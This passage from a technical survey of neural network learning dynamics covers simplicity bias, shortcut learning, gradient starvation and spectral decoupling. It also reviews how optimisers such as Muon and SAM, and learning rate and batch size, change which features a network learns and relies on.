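A feature that only repeats what the active neurons already supply correlates little with the residual, however well it predicts the target on its own. (In a related effect, gradient starvation, a feature loses its training signal because another already classifies the examples correctly.) A weak signal with conditional information does correlate with the residual, so in this account the network eventually learns it. Kunin and colleagues show that their description matches experiments in several kinds of network. Their proof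 that it matches gradient descent with infinitely small steps covers only diagonal linear networks, where every input has its own chain of weights as in the example above, and only as the starting weights approach zero. With large starting weights, the network instead shows the constant-kernel behaviour, learning all the patterns at once, each at its own rate.

### Simple functions and simple statistics

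The term "simplicity bias" has at least two meanings, which are easy to confuse because both concern what comes first in training. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI research should study training as it unfolds, distinguishes between them.

Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, and spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit the slow waves before the fast ones. A network trained to fit $\sin(x)+\sin(10x)$ would typically learn the broad shape first and the ripples later. The kernel account helps explain this because, for common kernels and evenly spread inputs, the largest eigenvalues belong to slowly varying functions. Lim and colleagues use "spectral bias" for the faster learning of any pattern with a large eigenvalue, whether or not it varies slowly. In the data of Shah and colleagues, fitting the seven alternating bands requires a faster-varying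 function than the single cut needed for the simple coordinate.

Distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones. According to experiments that Biderman and colleagues review, networks first use differences between the average inputs of the classes, then differences in how the inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Similarly, early in training, the predictions of language models first resemble the overall frequencies of words, then those of pairs, then those of triples.

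The two descriptions measure different things. Suppose that two classes have the same average but one is spread more widely around it. A smooth rule with a single hump separates them fairly well without high-frequency waves, but the network has to use the spread because the averages don't distinguish the classes. Not every network learns low frequencies before high ones. Kunin and colleagues found that networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face learn waves in order of the size of their coefficients.

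Biderman and colleagues suggest, as an open question, that both biases might come from one tendency to learn the most frequent patterns in the data. Networks would then learn low-order statistics and slow waves first only because these are common in nature. They also mention a protein-structure network that seemed to learn the three dimensions of space one after another, and say it is unclear which of the theories, if any, would have predicted this.

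### Predictivity and availability

In all these accounts a feature can come first because it is easy to extract, rather than because it predicts well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data in which they could vary the two properties separately. Each example has a label $y$ of $-1$ or $+1$ and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$:

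$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s\\ z_c\end{pmatrix}\Big|\,y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s\\ y\mu_c\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}1&\sigma_{sc}\\ \sigma_{sc}&1\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

Predictivity is the probability that a feature's sign matches the label, $\rho_i=\Pr(y=\mathrm{sign}(z_i))$, and the mean $\mu_i$ determines it. The core feature's predictivity is fixed at 0.9, and the shortcut's is at most 0.9. Within each class, the two features have a correlation of 0.6.

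To make the network's input, Hermann and colleagues multiply each of the two numbers, $z_s$ and $z_c$, by an amplification $\alpha_i$, place it along its own random direction $w_i$ in a 100-dimensional space, and add the results, so the input is $x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$. They vary availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature, mainly by changing the amplification. Their other method is nesting, which first passes a feature through a random nonlinear network, so the trained network has to undo more steps to recover it.

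To find out which feature a trained network uses, they present 900 points on a regular grid of $(z_s,z_c)$ values. Reliance is the agreement of the predictions $\hat{y}_i=\pm1$ with the sign of the shortcut minus their agreement with the sign of the core feature:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

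A network's reliance on the shortcut is 1 if it uses only the shortcut and $-1$ if it uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier, since the best classifier also makes some use of the shortcut. A positive value means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the statistics of the data justify.

When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the shortcut's weight and is right 90.7% of the time, hardly more than the 90% that the core feature achieves alone. A network that used only the shortcut would be right 85% of the time, almost six percentage points less than the best classifier. Because training and test data have the same distribution here, this would be a case of crowding out.

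Hermann and colleagues trained networks with eight layers, 128 units per layer and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They used squared loss and 100 passes through 3,200 examples, and averaged the results over ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, with a shortcut bias of 0.53 in one example. They also relied more on features nested behind fewer nonlinear layers.

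They then fixed the amplification ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85, and varied the size of the network. The bias grew with depth. To test the role of nonlinearity, they used two-layer networks, a ratio of 32 and a predictivity of 0.9 for both features. Networks with ReLU or tanh nonlinearities had a larger bias than linear networks with the same starting weights and data.

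Unfinished training is unlikely to explain all of the networks' bias toward the shortcut. At a ratio of 32, the variance of the shortcut's part of the input is about a thousand times that of the core feature's part, which delays learning of the core feature. But this delay also affects linear models, which Hermann and colleagues found relatively unbiased.

### A kernel argument for the bias

Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which concerns the function a wide network reaches at the end of training rather than the order of learning. They treat a network with one hidden layer as a kernel method, change the availability of one feature slightly, and ask how much the learned function changes. In a linear network both features matter equally. In a ReLU network the difference between the sensitivities to features 1 and 2 has the same sign as

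$$\alpha_1^2\mu_1^2-\alpha_2^2\mu_2^2 .$$

The effects of availability and predictivity thus multiply. Between equally predictive features, the network is more sensitive to the more available one. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the shortcut prevails when its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature.

The formula gives a direction but not a size. The derivatives of the change first differ between the two features at the ninth order, so the difference is extremely small for small changes. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples of each class lie close together.

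Evidence from images is more direct. Hermann and colleagues ran an experiment in which the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, and varied the relative size of the shapes. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, relied more on the larger shape, and at a size ratio of 4 it did so even when that shape was less predictive. This may help explain why networks often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object.

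Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive of the kind of bird, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell by far more than it would for the best possible classifier. They infer from this larger drop that the background is more available. The inference is by elimination, but a further experiment supports it. Enlarging the birds, deleting patches of background or turning the background grey all raised accuracy on birds with the wrong background.

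### Features shared by most of the examples

A feature can also come first because most of the training examples share it. Lim and colleagues analysed this case for linear networks. Their examples form clusters, where cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. In a data set with a shortcut, the large clusters contain the examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer, and the small clusters contain the exceptions. When the cluster means are at right angles to each other, the direction of mean $\mu_k$ has the eigenvalue

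$$\lambda_k=\sum_i\pi_i\sigma_i^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2 ,$$

so the network learns the directions of large clusters first. Lim and colleagues also derive the weight of each direction at the end of training with squared loss. Apart from its sign, which depends on the class, it is

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the clusters have no spread, this reduces to $1/\|\mu_k\|$, and the size of a cluster no longer matters once training is complete. If they do, the directions of large clusters keep a larger weight however long training lasts. Suppose there are four clusters with means of length 1, two with 47.5% of the examples each and two with 2.5% each. The formulas then give the following comparison between the directions of a large and a small cluster.

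| Variance within clusters | Ratio of learning speeds | Ratio of final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 13 |

When clusters are tight, the network learns the small clusters' directions late but almost fully. When they are broad, it learns all directions at similar speeds but ends up giving the small clusters' directions little weight. The ratio of learning speeds times the ratio of final weights is always 19, the ratio of the cluster sizes. How early a network learns a feature therefore differs from how heavily it finally relies on it, even though the same features lead in both.

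Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models and Lim and colleagues found a lasting bias, but the results are compatible. Amplifying an input doesn't change what the best linear model can predict, because a smaller weight makes up for it, but changing the share of examples in each cluster does change the best linear model, which is the model Lim and colleagues describe. Hermann and colleagues subtract the best classifier's reliance on a feature when they measure bias, so they would not count this effect. The effect comes from minimising the average loss with a linear function, so a better optimiser would not remove it. Lim and colleagues also show that it persists under a penalty on large outputs, a proposed remedy for shortcut learning.

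For real images, Lim and colleagues measured availability by how closely a set of labels $g$ matches the kernel's leading patterns, using $g^\top K g$ divided by the squared length of $g$ and by the overall size of $K$. They tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blonde hair. In both, the shortcut's labels had higher availability than the true ones. They had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so those labels were expected to match the predictions well. The higher availability is better evidence, because they did not select for it. They warn that the measure can miss a shortcut if a stronger one is present.

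### Spanish code and English prose

Language models also rely on some features more than on others that predict equally well. In one test, experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to tell Spanish code from English prose. Either the language or the presence of code was enough to classify every training example correctly. When they then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

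The experimenters repeated this with 663 pairs taken from 37 features of text, such as formality, capital letters and whether the text was true. They gave each feature a strength, a number chosen so that the difference between two strengths estimated how firmly the model would follow one feature over the other. They then tested each pair using strengths estimated from the other pairs, and correctly predicted which feature the model would follow for 92.4% of the pairs. Lying, harmfulness and flattery were among the weakest features, but they were stronger in a model with 27 billion parameters, most clearly harmfulness.

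A feature's strength depends on the learning method as well as the text. The experimenters also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations without changing the model. The ranking of features by strength for probes correlated at only 0.63 with the ranking for fine-tuning. For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how much it changed the average activations, which explained much less of its strength for fine-tuning. Telling the model in the prompt which feature to use usually moved fine-tuning towards that feature but hardly affected the probes.

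Because both features in a pair were perfectly predictive, any difference must come from availability in a broad sense. The test measured which feature the trained model followed, not which it learned first. The test is also preliminary. People designed the experiments, but AI tools did much of the work of running them. The experimenters thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but they gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

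### How the optimiser changes the order

Most of the theory so far assumes plain gradient descent. Muon, an optimiser that is popular for training large models, removes the main reason for the one-by-one order. Before each step it takes the matrix of gradients for a layer and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so that every direction gets an equally large update. For the two-layer linear networks described above, Jacobs and Burkholz show that the equation becomes

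$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}=\sqrt{\theta_j}\;\mathrm{sign}(\lambda_j-\theta_j).$$

$\lambda_j$ no longer affects how fast a weight grows, only the value at which it stops growing. In the event example, the flag's weight would reach its final value at about time 0.9 and the history's at 1.9. The flag would finish first because it is the weaker signal and its weight has a smaller final value.

This holds when Muon computes each gradient from all the training data. In practice, each step uses a small random batch, whose gradient is the true gradient plus noise. If the true gradient $g$ is much smaller than the noise, the noise often decides the sign, and the average of the sign over many batches is roughly proportional to $g$. The size of the gradient then matters again, and the average dynamics become

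$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}=\sqrt{\theta_j}\,(\lambda_j-\theta_j),$$

up to a change in the speed of time. Strong features again come first, though with shorter delays than under gradient descent unless the network has many layers. In experiments on reconstructing a matrix, Jacobs and Burkholz saw parallel learning with the full data and sequential learning with small batches.

The order in which a network learns features can be useful. In one experiment, a 20-layer diagonal linear network had to recover a target with only a few nonzero coefficients. Full-batch updates that used only the sign of each gradient reached a low training loss with the wrong coefficients, while small batches recovered the right ones.

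Their evidence from larger models is less direct, because they measured the effective rank of the weights at the end of training (roughly the number of directions a layer uses) rather than which features the models learned first. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. The effect was larger in an image model, where the effective rank of one part of the attention mechanism rose by about 42% over the range of batch sizes.

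Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can reverse the order. At each step it looks for the point within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights where the loss is approximately highest, and it uses the gradient from that point. The aim is to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analysed SAM for two-layer diagonal linear networks with logistic loss and a single training example, whose coordinates $\mu_1<\dots<\mu_d$ serve as features of increasing strength. Up to a change in the speed of time, the total weight on feature $j$ grows at the relative rate

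$$r_j=2\mu_j\left(1-\frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ increases with the size of the weights. Gradient descent corresponds to $\rho=0$, so strong features always grow fastest. Under SAM, the growth rate is highest for the feature whose strength is closest to $n/2\rho$. When the weights are small this is a minor feature, and as they grow it becomes a stronger one.

In one example from Moon and colleagues, the features have strengths 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, with $\rho=1$ and all weights starting at 0.4. Under gradient descent, the weakest feature would initially grow at a rate of 8 and the strongest at a rate of 16. Under SAM, the weakest has an initial rate of 3.9, while the strongest has a rate of $-0.4$ and so shrinks at first. Each feature then becomes the largest in turn, from weakest to strongest.

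This requires starting weights of intermediate size. If they are too small, all the weights shrink to zero, and if they are too large, the strongest feature leads from the start. Even in the intermediate range, the strongest feature eventually dominates if the loss goes to zero. Any one of the features would classify the single example correctly, so the result does not show that SAM finds weak signals that add information. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the minor features that SAM emphasised were background pixels.

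### Learning rate and batch size

In the linear model at the start of this section, doubling the learning rate makes the network learn every feature twice as fast, if the steps remain small, so the order stays the same. In practice, the learning rate affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that networks trained at high rates relied less on spurious features across artificial data, modified image collections and photographs of faces and birds. The networks ranged from small fully connected ones to a vision transformer, and most were trained until they classified every training example correctly. Large learning rates worked at least as well as changes to batch size, momentum or weight penalties for making networks both robust in this way and easy to compress.

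According to the paper, networks learn the spurious feature first at any learning rate, but the rate affects what happens next. At a high rate, the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong about the examples in which the spurious feature misleads. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, penalises confident errors heavily. Suppose that the spurious feature misleads in a tenth of the examples and that the network follows it in every example. If the network's outputs have a magnitude of 1, these exceptions account for 32% of the total logistic loss. If the magnitude is 5, they account for 99%, and almost all the pressure to change the weights comes from them.

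In the experiments, the peak share of the training loss that came from exceptions correlated strongly with the final accuracy on data without the spurious correlation. That fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it, since the learning rate could affect both in other ways. The mechanism also works only if the training data contain exceptions. Most of the artificial and modified datasets contained between 2.5% and 10%. Without any, minimizing the loss would not push the network away from the shortcut.

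In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) find that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on small random batches, reduces reliance on shortcuts, and that the effect is stronger with smaller batches and larger learning rates. Gradient descent on the full data does not reduce this reliance and may increase it. They prove the effect for linear models and observe it in deep networks on several benchmarks.

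Small batches thus seem to have opposite effects, restoring the strongest-first order under Muon but reducing the use of shortcuts under SGD. However, Jacobs and Burkholz study the order of learning, while Mirzaie and colleagues study final reliance on shortcuts. In Jacobs and Burkholz's model, zero-mean noise doesn't change the expected course of gradient descent, so their theory can't explain the benefit under SGD.

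Tuning these settings does not always prevent crowding out. It did not help in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, possibly because the seven bands were too hard to learn while the simple coordinate was present. A lack of exceptions can't be the reason, because a rule based on the simple coordinate gets about 5% of their examples wrong, well within the range where large learning rates helped elsewhere.

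## How one learned feature holds back others

Gradient descent learns a feature with a small variance late, but it does learn it if training continues long enough. A network can also, in practice, never learn a feature because a stronger feature has removed the errors that the network would have used to learn it. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

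### Examples that stop teaching

Take a classifier with labels $y=\pm1$ and a single output $f(x)$, whose sign is its prediction. The margin $m=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and an example pushes the weight $w_j$ by

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j}=\sigma(-m)\;y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j},\qquad \sigma(-m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

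The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the example's gradient weight, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. It depends only on the total margin, regardless of which features produced it. A strong feature that raises an example's margin from 0 to 5 therefore reduces the example's contribution to learning every other feature by a factor of 75.

Suppose a linear classifier has two perfectly predictive inputs, $x_1=3y$ and $x_2=y$, and weights that start at zero. Both gradients contain the same factor $\sigma(-m)$, where $m=3w_1+w_2$ is the margin, so $w_1$ is always three times $w_2$ and the margin equals $10w_2$. When the margin reaches 5, $w_2$ is only 0.5, and the classifier gives the right class a probability of 62% on an example that contains only the second input. Without the first input, the same amount of training would have brought $w_2$ to 2.6 and the probability to 93%. With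 the first input present, $w_2$ grows only logarithmically and would need more than a billion times as much training to reach 2.6.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed a feature that is weak because it is rare. All examples of one class contain feature $x_1$, a share $r$ of them also contain $x_2$, and the other class contains neither. For a small ReLU network, and under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, they proved a limit on what the network learns about $x_2$. If training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$, then its probability for an example with $x_2$ alone is at most

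$$\sigma\!\left(r\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right).$$

With $r=0.1$ and training to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%, although $x_2$ never occurs in the other class.

The researchers also trained a network to tell dogs from cats in photographs where they had made the dogs brighter and the cats darker. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The network clearly relied on brightness, but this result doesn't isolate gradient starvation, because brightness is also easy to extract and the network would probably have learned it first anyway.

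### Two coupled features

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the effect a formal definition. They assume a very wide network, whose output is approximately linear in its weights, so that $\hat{\mathbf y}=\Phi_0\theta$ for the vector of outputs on the training examples. With $Y$ the diagonal matrix of labels, they take the singular value decomposition $Y\Phi_0=USV^\top$. Each row of $V^\top$ is a feature, the singular value $s_j$ is its strength, and the entry $U_{ij}$ measures how much it contributes to example $i$. The network's response to the features is

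$$\mathbf z=U^\top Y\hat{\mathbf y}.$$

If $z_j^*$ is the response to feature $j$ at the end of training, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{\partial z_j^*}{\partial (s_i^2)}<0 .$$

Making feature $i$ stronger makes the trained network use feature $j$ less. Features here are mathematical directions, which need not match anything a person would name, such as colour or shape.

Their theorem covers binary classification with cross-entropy and weight decay, a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights. In its smallest case there are two examples and two features, feature 1 is the stronger, and $U$ is a rotation by an angle $\varphi$:

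$$U=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\varphi$ is zero, each example has its own feature, and neither feature affects the other. If $\varphi$ is small but positive, feature 1 also helps to classify the second example. Strengthening feature 1 then raises that example's margin and lowers its gradient weight, which reduces the main gradient contribution to learning feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that $\partial z_2^*/\partial (s_1^2)$ is negative. They argue that the same reasoning applies to each pair of features in larger problems, but their proof covers only two features.

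One experiment illustrates the effect with two classes of points in a plane, arranged as interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them. The points were then shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, with a gap of 0.1. After this change, the network used almost only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

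### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a network trained on a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. The network can learn to follow the arrows, and then training doesn't push it to learn chess. They see the problem as the network's failure to learn chess rather than its use of the arrows, so a remedy can leave the strong feature in place as long as the network also learns the others.

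Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights by a penalty on the outputs:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2 .$$

To derive it, they describe training through a variable $\alpha_i$ for each example, which at the optimum equals the gradient weight $\sigma(-m_i)$. Under weight decay, the equation for $\alpha$ contains the matrix $US^2U^\top$, which mixes the examples and so couples the features. Under the output penalty, $S^2$ meets $S^{-2}$ and cancels, leaving

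$$\dot\alpha_i=\eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}-\frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right),$$

with no reference to any other example. Setting this to zero gives $\sigma(-m_i)=\lambda m_i$, so every example has the same finite target margin, about 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$. A strong feature can no longer push some margins far above the others.

However, the penalty does not determine which feature supplies the margin. In the example with inputs $3y$ and $y$, the weights would still grow in a three-to-one ratio and stop when the margin reached its target. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also notes that the method requires data in which no single simple feature predicts perfectly.

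Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, while an artificial colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% with training on grey pictures. Tests on blank coloured pictures showed that both networks trained in colour had learned to use it, but the one trained with spectral decoupling made much less confident predictions from it, so shape could outweigh colour. Spectral decoupling also lowered accuracy on the training data from 91.1% to 70.0%. That loss is reasonable when the aim is to remove a shortcut, but not when the strong signal remains valid and the aim is to stop it from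 crowding out weaker ones. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned every method on the test environment.

On the CelebA celebrity photographs, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy (here, accuracy on blond men) from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant used for this task had separate settings for each hair colour, so part of the gain may come from rebalancing the classes. Accuracy on ordinary, unshifted test pictures rose only slightly, from 92.8% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.2% to 70.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It rose much more on CIFAR-10 pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the network, from 30.1% to 67.7%.

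### Why squared loss is different

Most forecasters minimise squared error, and the argument does not carry over to them directly. With the loss $\frac12(y-f)^2$, the factor in the gradient is the residual $y-f$. If one puts squared loss into the setting of Pezeshki and colleagues, with the same weight decay, the problem separates into one equation per feature, with the solution

$$z_j^*=\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}\sum_i U_{ij}.$$

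No other feature's strength appears, so by their definition starvation cannot occur.

The same is true of a linear forecaster with two standardised inputs whose correlation is $\rho$. If the best weight for the second input is $w_2^*$ and the model has so far fitted only the first, the push on the second weight is

$$\mathbb E\big[x_2\,(y-f)\big]=(1-\rho^2)\,w_2^* .$$

If a second input is uncorrelated with the first, its gradient is not reduced, however well the first input predicts the target. If their correlation is 0.95, only about a tenth of the second input's gradient remains, because the first input already accounts for the rest.

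If a forecaster trained on squared error ignores the event flag from the earlier example, the cause must therefore be something else. The flag's weight may grow slowly because the flag has small variance, or training may have stopped on the plateau before the network learned it. If promotions tended to follow high sales, the sales history would already account for part of their effect. Noise can also hide a weak effect, but not this flag's. With 1,000 steps of data, the error in the flag's estimated weight would be about 0.08, which could hide an effect of 0.1 but not one of 2.

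Squared loss does not stop a stronger input from limiting the weight on a redundant one. With the inputs $3y$ and $y$, the second weight stops at 0.1, when the residual reaches zero, whereas under cross-entropy it would keep growing, even if slowly. Squared loss also does not remove every preference for available features, since Hermann and colleagues found their shortcut bias in networks trained with it.

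The contrast also holds only when the loss applies to the raw output. Some classifiers convert their outputs to probabilities before taking the squared error. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) derives an extra factor proportional to $p(1-p)$ for this case, where $p$ is the probability of the right class, and finds slower learning than under cross-entropy. With two classes, the gradient weight at a margin of 5 would be about 0.00004, compared with 0.0067 under cross-entropy. Conversely, a forecaster that divides the target's range into bins and predicts which bin the target falls in is a classifier, so the argument for cross-entropy applies to it.

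### Exceptions that the network memorises

Starvation affects the examples that the strong feature classifies correctly. The exceptions, which it misclassifies, have negative margins and gradient weights above 0.5. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why the network may still not learn the core feature from these exceptions, despite their large gradient weights.

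Each example in the experiment has 300 inputs. One always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and has ten times the scale. The other 298 are noise. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. On test data where the shortcut agrees with the label in only 10% of cases, its accuracy was below 40%. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% on those where it was wrong. The classifier had used the noise inputs to fit the training examples where the shortcut was wrong, which amounts to memorising them.

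When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because of its larger scale, the shortcut needs only a tenth of the usual weight. The model can then use small weights on the noise inputs to correct the few examples the shortcut gets wrong, since with hundreds of noise inputs each example has an almost unique pattern. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect input when the shortcut's scale and the number of inputs are large enough and the exceptions few enough. This can happen even when the model has no more weights than examples.

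They also prove that if every training example must have the same margin, and there are fewer inputs than examples, the only solution is to use the perfect input alone. Squared loss imposes this requirement because it penalises margins above 1 as well as those below. Ordinary least squares on the same data would therefore put all the weight on the perfect input, given enough steps.

### A digit above a photograph

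The best-known demonstration of complete neglect in images is MNIST-CIFAR, which Shah and colleagues built from two standard image collections. Each picture has a handwritten digit in its top half and a photograph in its bottom half. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, although the photographs are harder to classify. The network GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

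Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of image network on 50,000 of the combined pictures. All four classified the test pictures perfectly. Replacing the digits at random reduced their accuracy to chance, while replacing the photographs at random had no effect on their accuracy or confidence. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports the same pattern, with an accuracy of about 48% after randomising the digits and 99.9% after randomising the photographs. On these data, the photograph adds no information to what the digit already provides, so the networks lose no accuracy by ignoring it until the digits become unreliable.

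Shah and colleagues also proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that each predict the label perfectly, one through a single threshold and the other through a more complicated rule. The network learned the first and left its weights on the second close to their starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, under which an example contributes fully to the gradient until its margin $m$ reaches 1 and not at all beyond that. Once every example has passed that margin, the gradient is exactly zero, so further training would not change the weights.

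A network may carry information about the photograph internally even if its answer ignores it. Yunis re-examined MNIST-CIFAR with a small fully connected network. Swapping the digits between classes gave an error of nearly 100%, and swapping the photographs changed nothing, as in the original experiment. The strongest directions in the first layer's weights looked like digit detectors. Over many rounds, Yunis then trained new networks from scratch, keeping their weights out of the strongest directions of all earlier networks. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 60%, so these networks depended on the photographs. Training with Muon, the optimiser that gives every direction an equally large update, did not produce this dependence.

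To test whether the networks carried information about the photographs, Yunis trained a linear probe on the combined middle layers of five networks. The probe distinguished cars from trucks 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. So even the networks whose answers depended little on the photographs appear to have carried some information about them.

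Yunis warns that these figures are probably too high, because the probe is nearly as powerful as the original network. Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, adds that, more generally, a linear probe can succeed even on random features if there are enough of them. So the probe may be reading what is left of the picture after it passes through partly random weights, rather than something the network learned. Comparing it with a probe on an untrained network would help to distinguish these possibilities. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) argues for a stronger form of neglect, in which a network effectively forgets all its other features, including those it had by chance at the start, if its simple features fit the training set perfectly.

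### Suppression step by step

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) tracks how a core feature is suppressed as a nonlinear network trains. Each input has $d$ coordinates, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, the XOR of the first two coordinates. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction $q$ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are noise. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. Without the shortcut, such a network would need on the order of $\log(d)/\eta$ steps to learn the XOR rule, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

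The first phase, Ia, is very short, on the order of $\sqrt{\log(d)/d}\,/\eta$ steps. Each neuron has a weight on the shortcut and an output weight that determines which class it supports. If the two weights have opposite signs, training pushes the shortcut weight through zero until the signs match.

In phase Ib, which takes about $\log\log(d)/\eta$ steps, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. Nothing holds back the XOR weights yet, and they grow at a similar relative rate. But the extra push they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, so they remain close to their starting size. By the end of the phase, the network's prediction is the sign of the shortcut.

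Phase II takes up most of the training. The ordinary examples now have a margin of about $\bar\gamma$ and the exceptions one of about $-\bar\gamma$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average squared shortcut weight. A neuron's shortcut weight changes at each step by roughly

$$\Delta w_{\text{sp}}\approx \eta\,w_{\text{sp}}\big(1-q-\sigma(\bar\gamma)\big),$$

so its growth slows as the margin rises. The ordinary examples have a gradient weight of about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, and the growth of the XOR weights shrinks by a similar factor. This is where one feature's success actively holds back another. After about as many steps as XOR alone would need, accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions as $d$ grows.

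The proof requires $q$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so exceptions must become rarer as the number of coordinates grows. It also covers only a limited training time. If $q$ stays fixed, the shortcut weights stop growing once $\bar\gamma$ reaches $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. In simulations with 100 coordinates and enough exceptions, several neurons then learned XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long this takes in a simplified model with one neuron. Once the shortcut weight has settled, ordinary examples have a gradient weight of $q$ and exceptions one of $1-q$, which gives an average of $2q(1-q)$. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

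$$R=2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If the other feature's weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut weight after about 18 units of time when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 84 units when 1% are, and 570 units when 0.1% are. One unit is $1/\eta$ steps. The time is finite for any positive share of exceptions but grows without limit as the share approaches zero.

### Separate subnetworks

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied what happens after a network has learned the shortcut. In one task, the label depends on whether the number of $-1$s among ten coordinates is even or odd. The spurious feature follows the same kind of rule on four other coordinates. It is much easier to learn because it involves fewer coordinates, and it agrees with the label in 90% of the examples. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, using cross-entropy loss and new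 examples throughout training.

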